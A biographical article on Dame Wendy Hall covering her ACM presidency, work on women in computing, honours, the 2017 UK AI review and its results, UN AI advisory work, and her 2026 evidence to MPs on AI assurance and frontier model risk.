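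Many people thought the "A" in ACM stood for "American", and Hall wanted to make the society properly international. During her two years as president, the society set up regional councils for Europe, India and China, which she regards as her main legacy at the ACM. The job also suited her efforts to build a worldwide network of Web Science laboratories, because she could talk to a university about Web Science one day and go to an ACM meeting the next.

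### Women in computing

In 1988 Hall and a colleague, Gill Lovegrove, realised that there were no women in any of the three years of Southampton's computer science degree, although there had been in the past. They wrote a paper about it, Hall's first on the shortage of women in computer science, and she has campaigned on the issue ever since.

Hall blames the personal computer, or at least the way companies sold it, for the shortage of women in computing. By her account, quite a lot of women worked in the field in the 1950s and 1960s. Then home computers arrived in the 1980s as "toys for the boys", and a scientific culture quickly became a "geek culture". She offers no figures for this interpretation. In 2018 she acknowledged that thirty years of effort had not solved the problem.

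Asked what she would try if money were no object, Hall suggested teaching girls science separately from boys. She believes she gained a great deal from her girls' school, where nobody told her mathematics was for boys. But she acknowledged that pupils also benefit from mixed schools, and that she did not know how well separate science classes had worked in schools that had tried them.

Hall has mixed feelings about awards and lists for women. They help conference organisers who claim not to know any female speakers, but they also put women "in a box marked 'women'". When the BCS made her a Distinguished Fellow, its draft press release described her as one of the best-known women in computer science. She objected that she was a well-known computer scientist who happened to be a woman.

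The British Science Association praised her campaigning, among other things, when it chose her as its honorary president for a year from September 2026, according to the University of Southampton's *Dame Wendy Hall appointed President of the British Science Association* (2026).

### Honours and the Regius chair

In 2000, Hall was completely surprised to receive a CBE, a national award, for her work on the EPSRC's council. The same year, the Royal Academy of Engineering elected her a Fellow (FREng) for Microcosm. She recalls that the Academy then had only fifteen to seventeen female Fellows.

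She became a dame (DBE) in the 2009 New Year Honours, when BBC News called her a "pioneer of cyberspace". The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, elected her a Fellow (FRS) the same year. Her nomination cited her research on how people interact with large multimedia systems, and mentioned the Semantic Web and Web Science. She considers the fellowship the highest recognition from other scientists. "I didn't even know they let computer scientists in", she told Archives of IT. The Society had no separate committee for computer science then, so she went through an engineering panel.

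Hall chaired the Royal Society's publishing board from 2017 to 2022 and has edited its journal *Royal Society Open Science* since 2022. She connects these jobs with her long interest in digital libraries and in open access, which makes research papers free to read. She also co-chairs the ACM's publications board.

The ACM made her a Fellow in 2010 for her contributions to the Semantic Web and Web Science and for her service to the society. She had waited until her presidency ended before letting her nomination go forward.

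In February 2017 Southampton announced that Hall would be its Regius Professor of Computer Science. A Regius chair is a rare professorship that a British monarch has founded or given a royal title. The title honours the university's standing in the subject as well as its holder.

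## Advising the British government and the United Nations on AI, 2017 to 2026

Hall's first policy post, on the EPSRC's council, had dealt with research funding. Early in 2017 she got a phone call "totally out of the blue" asking her to co-chair a government review of AI. Her co-chair was Jérôme Pesenti, then chief executive of the AI company BenevolentTech.

Hall told Archives of IT that part of the spark was probably the World Economic Forum at Davos that January, where world leaders received a book about a "fourth industrial revolution". Davos can hardly be the whole explanation. In the same month, a consultation paper on industrial strategy identified AI as a major opportunity, according to a UK government press release (2017).

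### The Hall-Pesenti review

On 1 March 2017 Hall and Pesenti went to 10 Downing Street, where the government asked for a draft by the end of April and a nearly finished report by mid-July, so that ministers could read it over the summer. A secretariat wrote the text while the two chairs "steered and managed". At this first meeting they also heard that a good report could become a Sector Deal. Hall did not know at the time that this meant an agreement in which government and an industry both commit money.

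The report, *Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK*, came out on 15 October 2017. Its 18 proposals fall under four headings (UK government, *Recommendations of the review*, 2017).

The review's main proposal on data was for "data trusts", standard agreements for sharing data safely. Without one, a hospital that holds scans and a company that wants to train a program on them would have to negotiate their own terms from scratch. The review also recommended that publicly funded researchers publish their data in machine-readable formats, and that anyone entitled to read published research be allowed to analyse it with software, unless the resulting product replaced the original work.

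Under the skills proposals, industry would pay for a first group of 300 master's students. Government and universities would create at least 200 extra PhD places, and add more each year. New Turing AI Fellowships would attract researchers from abroad, and universities would look into one-year conversion courses for graduates in other subjects.

**Research.** Under the proposals, the Alan Turing Institute, then the national institute for data science, would also cover AI and expand beyond five universities. Universities would use clearer rules for licensing inventions and forming companies, and research bodies would negotiate together for computing capacity.

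The proposals on adoption included a new AI Council to help coordinate the field. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, would work with the Turing Institute on how organisations should explain decisions made with AI. Other proposals covered exports, guidance for businesses and the use of AI in public services.

Hall and Pesenti treated wider ethical questions as beyond the scope of a review about industry, and this weakened their proposal for data trusts. The parties to each trust agreement would be the organisations that held the data and those that wanted to use them. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee pointed out, in *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, that the people whose data went into a trust would have no say in its decisions. In *Bottom-up Data Trusts* (2019), Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed that people pool their legal rights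 over their own data and hand them to a trustee with a duty to act in their interests.

Lawrence is a professor of machine learning at Cambridge and later sat on the AI Council with Hall. He also chairs ai@cam, the university's AI programme. *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI*, a report from ai@cam, argues that neither technology nor policy had been "well connected to social need" over ten years. That criticism covers much more than the review, including Lawrence's own time on the Council.

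### What the government carried out

Ministers announced the Sector Deal in April 2018. Hall and Pesenti, who by then was Facebook's vice president of AI, signed its foreword alongside two cabinet ministers. Hall joked about whether she and Pesenti would have to find the money if the government defaulted.

The business department's *Industrial Strategy Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal* (BEIS, 2018) values the deal at up to £0.95 billion, though it is usually described as worth £1 billion. Government, industry and universities together promised up to £603 million of new funding, and up to £342 million came from existing budgets. A UK government press release (2018) puts the government's new money at just over £300 million, about a third of the total.

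The deal was explicitly a response to the review, so this part of Hall's influence is easy to document. The table compares some of the review's proposals with the results listed in the UK government's *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021).

| Proposal in 2017 | Result by May 2021 |
|---|---|
| Data trusts | Three pilots, on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and public services in Greenwich |
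| 300 master's students paid for by industry | 18 organisations had funded places or work placements; the list gives no number of students |
| At least 200 extra PhD places | 16 training centres, with 1,000 PhDs planned over five years |
| Conversion courses | Up to 2,500 places, including up to 1,000 government scholarships |
| Turing AI Fellowships | £46 million of funding |
| Guidance on explaining AI decisions | Published |
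| AI Council | In operation |

The proposals on skills were the most successful. A thousand PhDs over five years met the review's minimum of 200 a year, and the fellowships have continued. Oxford University's *New Turing AI Fellows will help strengthen the UK's AI capability* (2026) announced two more that November. But the government was assessing its own work, and it mostly counted places and money. The list doesn't show how many of the students finished or stayed in Britain, or whether any pilot became a permanent data trust.

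The proposal on analysing published research is missing from the list. In 2022 the government proposed a broad copyright exception for this kind of analysis, then dropped it the next year after the creative industries objected.

Hall became the UK's AI Skills Champion. She told Archives of IT that the title just meant she could stay involved, and that much of the work went through the BCS.

### The choice of the Turing Institute

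In the same interview Hall called the decision to build on the Alan Turing Institute "quite controversial". The institute was young and had not proved itself, and the review was giving it more status and therefore more money. She thought the institute had "the right name" and that it was the wrong time to set up a separate AI institute. She also saw no sense in having one national body for data science and another for AI.

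Hall acknowledged the institute's main weakness. Much of its funding came from universities, so it struggled to work out what it should do that they did not, and she said only time would tell whether it could.

The decision looks worse in hindsight. The institute became the national body for AI, but its role remained in doubt. In 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, pressed it to concentrate on defence and national security. Stan (2026) reports in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* that George Williamson, who previously ran a government unit making gadgets for the spy agencies, took over in 2026 and has made "national resilience" the main focus, which includes protecting critical systems and spotting disinformation from foreign states.

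Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026) reported on 30 November that a midterm review had found "positive progress", after some critics had wanted to wind the institute down. The institute has survived, but with a narrower purpose than Hall and Pesenti gave it. A new institute might have had an easier start, but it would also have had to decide what to do that universities were not already doing.

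### The AI Council and its end

The AI Council, which had only an advisory role, began work in 2019 with the entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub as chair. In January 2021 it published an *AI Roadmap*, which called for a national strategy, and the government produced one that September.

Hall has said that the review "effectively led to" the national strategy. The claim is reasonable if the Council counts as the link between them. The UK government's *AI Council* (2023), which announced the Council's closure, credits it with a key role in the strategy. Such notices are usually generous, but the order of events supports what this one says about the Council's role.

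In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, members of the AI Council sent the government a memo urging rapid action on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that such products use. Lawrence then led a group that wrote the Council's *The UK foundation Models Opportunity* (2023).

The AI Council last met on 21 June 2023, and the minutes (AI Council, 2023) list both Hall and Lawrence as present. Officials said they wanted a more flexible arrangement, in which experts from across technology would advise as needed. Members asked that the new arrangement still provide "critical challenge". They also said Britain should try to influence AI products before companies released them, an argument Hall made to MPs three years later.

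The official reason for ending the Council was that members' terms, of up to three years, were running out. That does not explain why ministers did not appoint new members. The minister's answer to Parliament, in *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* (Scully, 2023), was that a wider group would bring more diverse advice.

A separate government board on data ethics closed the same year. Lawrence was its interim chair, and Computer Weekly (2023) quotes him saying "there was no conversation with me" before the decision.

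### The Ada Lovelace Institute and *Four Internets*

In 2020 Hall became chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body the Nuffield Foundation set up to study how data and AI affect people and society. The institute took up many questions that the review had left out. Biographies of Hall disagree about when she left the post.

Hall also wrote about how governments control the internet. In 2018 she told Archives of IT that she could imagine China running the world's internet, and that she thought about this a lot. She and Kieron O'Hara, her co-author on *A Framework for Web Science*, developed the subject into a book, *Four Internets* (2021).

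O'Hara and Hall argue that the internet is technically one network but that four ideas of how to govern it compete, each of which they name after a place. The Silicon Valley internet is open, and anyone can connect to it and build on it without permission. The Brussels internet is well-behaved and protects privacy and other rights, even if this restricts what companies can do. In the commercial Washington internet, the owners of networks and data may profit from them, and markets settle most disputes. In the Beijing internet, the government watches and filters what people do online in the name of social order.

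They treat Russia separately, as a "spoiler" that exploits the openness of other countries' networks without offering a model others would want to copy.

The four overlap in practice. An American company may follow European privacy rules everywhere because running two systems costs more than running one. O'Hara and Hall do not expect any of the four to win, and would rather keep them connected than see the network split. This helps explain why Hall favours talking to China even though she dislikes some of what its government does.

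### The United Nations

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed Hall to his 39-member High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which published *Governing AI for Humanity* in September 2024.

They argued for UN involvement largely because many countries had no part in other initiatives. They examined seven international initiatives on AI governance and found that seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, belonged to none.

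The UN advisory body made seven proposals:

- a scientific panel to report on what researchers know about AI
- a policy dialogue between governments, twice a year
- an exchange to bring together the many bodies that write technical standards
- a network for training and sharing expertise
- a global fund, so that poorer countries could obtain computing power and data
- a common framework for governing data used in AI
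- a small AI office within the UN's own staff

It stopped short of recommending an international agency with powers of inspection.

The UN has adopted the proposals for a scientific panel and a dialogue, with changes. Member states agreed to both in principle in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a panel of 40 scientists and an annual dialogue, starting in Geneva in July 2026. The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026. On the proposed fund, member states only asked the Secretary-General, in the Compact, for ideas about voluntary financing.

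The panel can publish evidence but cannot make rules, so its effect depends on whether governments listen. Hall's part is hard to identify because all 39 members signed one report. She has described the work as hard but fascinating.

### Evidence to MPs, April 2026

Hall and Lawrence gave evidence together to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee on 14 April 2026. The transcript is titled *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

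Her main proposal was that Britain should lead in AI assurance, which means testing and evaluating AI products so that others can judge whether they are safe. She said companies can currently release anything to the public, "like we are running an experiment that we cannot undo". She thought Britain had a head start. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is in her view the best of its kind in the world, and the National Physical Laboratory is setting up a centre for AI measurement.

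Hall did not say who would make a company submit its product for testing. In 2024 she had argued against copying the approach of the European Union, whose AI Act places legal duties on companies according to how risky a use of AI is. Without a legal duty to test, assurance depends on customers refusing to buy untested products, and a company that gives its product away to the public may never face that pressure.

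Lawrence supported assurance but doubted that specialist AI firms would work it out on their own. He expected the important lessons to come from people who use AI in their own field, such as a nurse who starts a company to help other nurses enter data. He also said that anyone could now create software "trivially", but Hall disagreed because someone still has to check it at every step.

Lawrence and Hall held similar views on adoption. Lawrence described a project, costing about £20,000, in which South Cambridgeshire council was working with the universities of Cambridge and Liverpool on software that the council's planning officers deploy themselves. Hall said her university was doing similar work in Southampton and Hampshire. She wanted every hospital, council and company to have "AI champions" with enough training to help their colleagues, and she opposed imposing systems from the centre.

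An MP asked whether Britain had outsourced its AI to private billionaires with no loyalty to the country. Hall answered "Yes". Lawrence said, more cautiously, that the companies were not evil but that their incentives differed from the interests of British citizens. The question became more pressing in June, when the US government temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models, as Stan reports.

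Their remedies also differed. Hall wanted money spread among people who would build examples for others to copy, as early website builders had done. Lawrence thought the government should use the competition regulator's existing powers over large technology companies to give small firms more room to compete. He also wanted Britain to learn more from Europe, specifically from how Germany and Finland support their industries.

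### China and the UN

Hall told the committee that China was "acting as the good guy" on AI governance, because it backed the UN's work and released many of its models openly while the United States rejected regulation. She acknowledged that China also uses AI for military purposes.

She complained that security rules prevented her students from using Chinese models, and compared this with allowing patients to buy only American drugs, even if a Chinese one could cure cancer. The comparison is incomplete, because a regulator can test a drug before patients take it, but nobody yet has a reliable way to show that a model contains no hidden behaviour. Her own assurance industry would have to solve that problem before the comparison worked.

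Tsinghua University in Beijing made Hall a guest professor in 2008. By 2018 she was on an advisory board there and visiting China two or three times a year. She was already saying then that Britain had to learn to work with China because China would be dominant in AI, and her view has been consistent since.

She also wanted Britain to support the UN's work publicly. She hoped for standards that included a right to know whether AI made a video or whether a voice on the phone is human.

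She said that, with the AI Council gone, she could see no independent source of advice to the British government. Lawrence thought the government got plenty of advice, but mostly from people with something to sell. In September the government named Jade Leung as a security adviser to its AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung brings expertise, but she also helps to run a government institute, so her appointment does not replace a council of outsiders.

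### "They cry wolf all the time"

A week before the hearing, Anthropic had said that its new model, Mythos, was too dangerous to release. Hall told the MPs that AI companies "cry wolf all the time". She accepted that Anthropic was partly being careful, but thought much of the claim was marketing, meant to persuade customers they had to buy the product to keep up. She recalled that OpenAI had said the same about a model in February 2019.

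The precedent is fair. That model was GPT-2, and OpenAI released it in full nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

Mythos has turned out differently. The best evidence comes from the AI Security Institute, which Hall praised and which tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April an early version of Mythos became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended network. In December the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, about two OpenAI models that had beaten its most difficult simulated network.

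Hall may be right that Anthropic's warning helped to sell its products, but the institute's results suggest the warning was not another false alarm. The government has also become more worried, and in October the Cabinet Office announced protective measures in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

She had also told the committee that AI was not moving as quickly as the companies claimed, so "we have time to develop the metrics". In 2018 she had correctly predicted that there would be no general AI within five years, and had warned against assuming that machines would never outsmart most people. Her judgement in April looks less secure, because models had solved the institute's hardest test by December and international standards usually take years to agree. The institute measured the change, which supports her faith in British testing, but it will now need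 a harder test to tell whether the next model is more dangerous.
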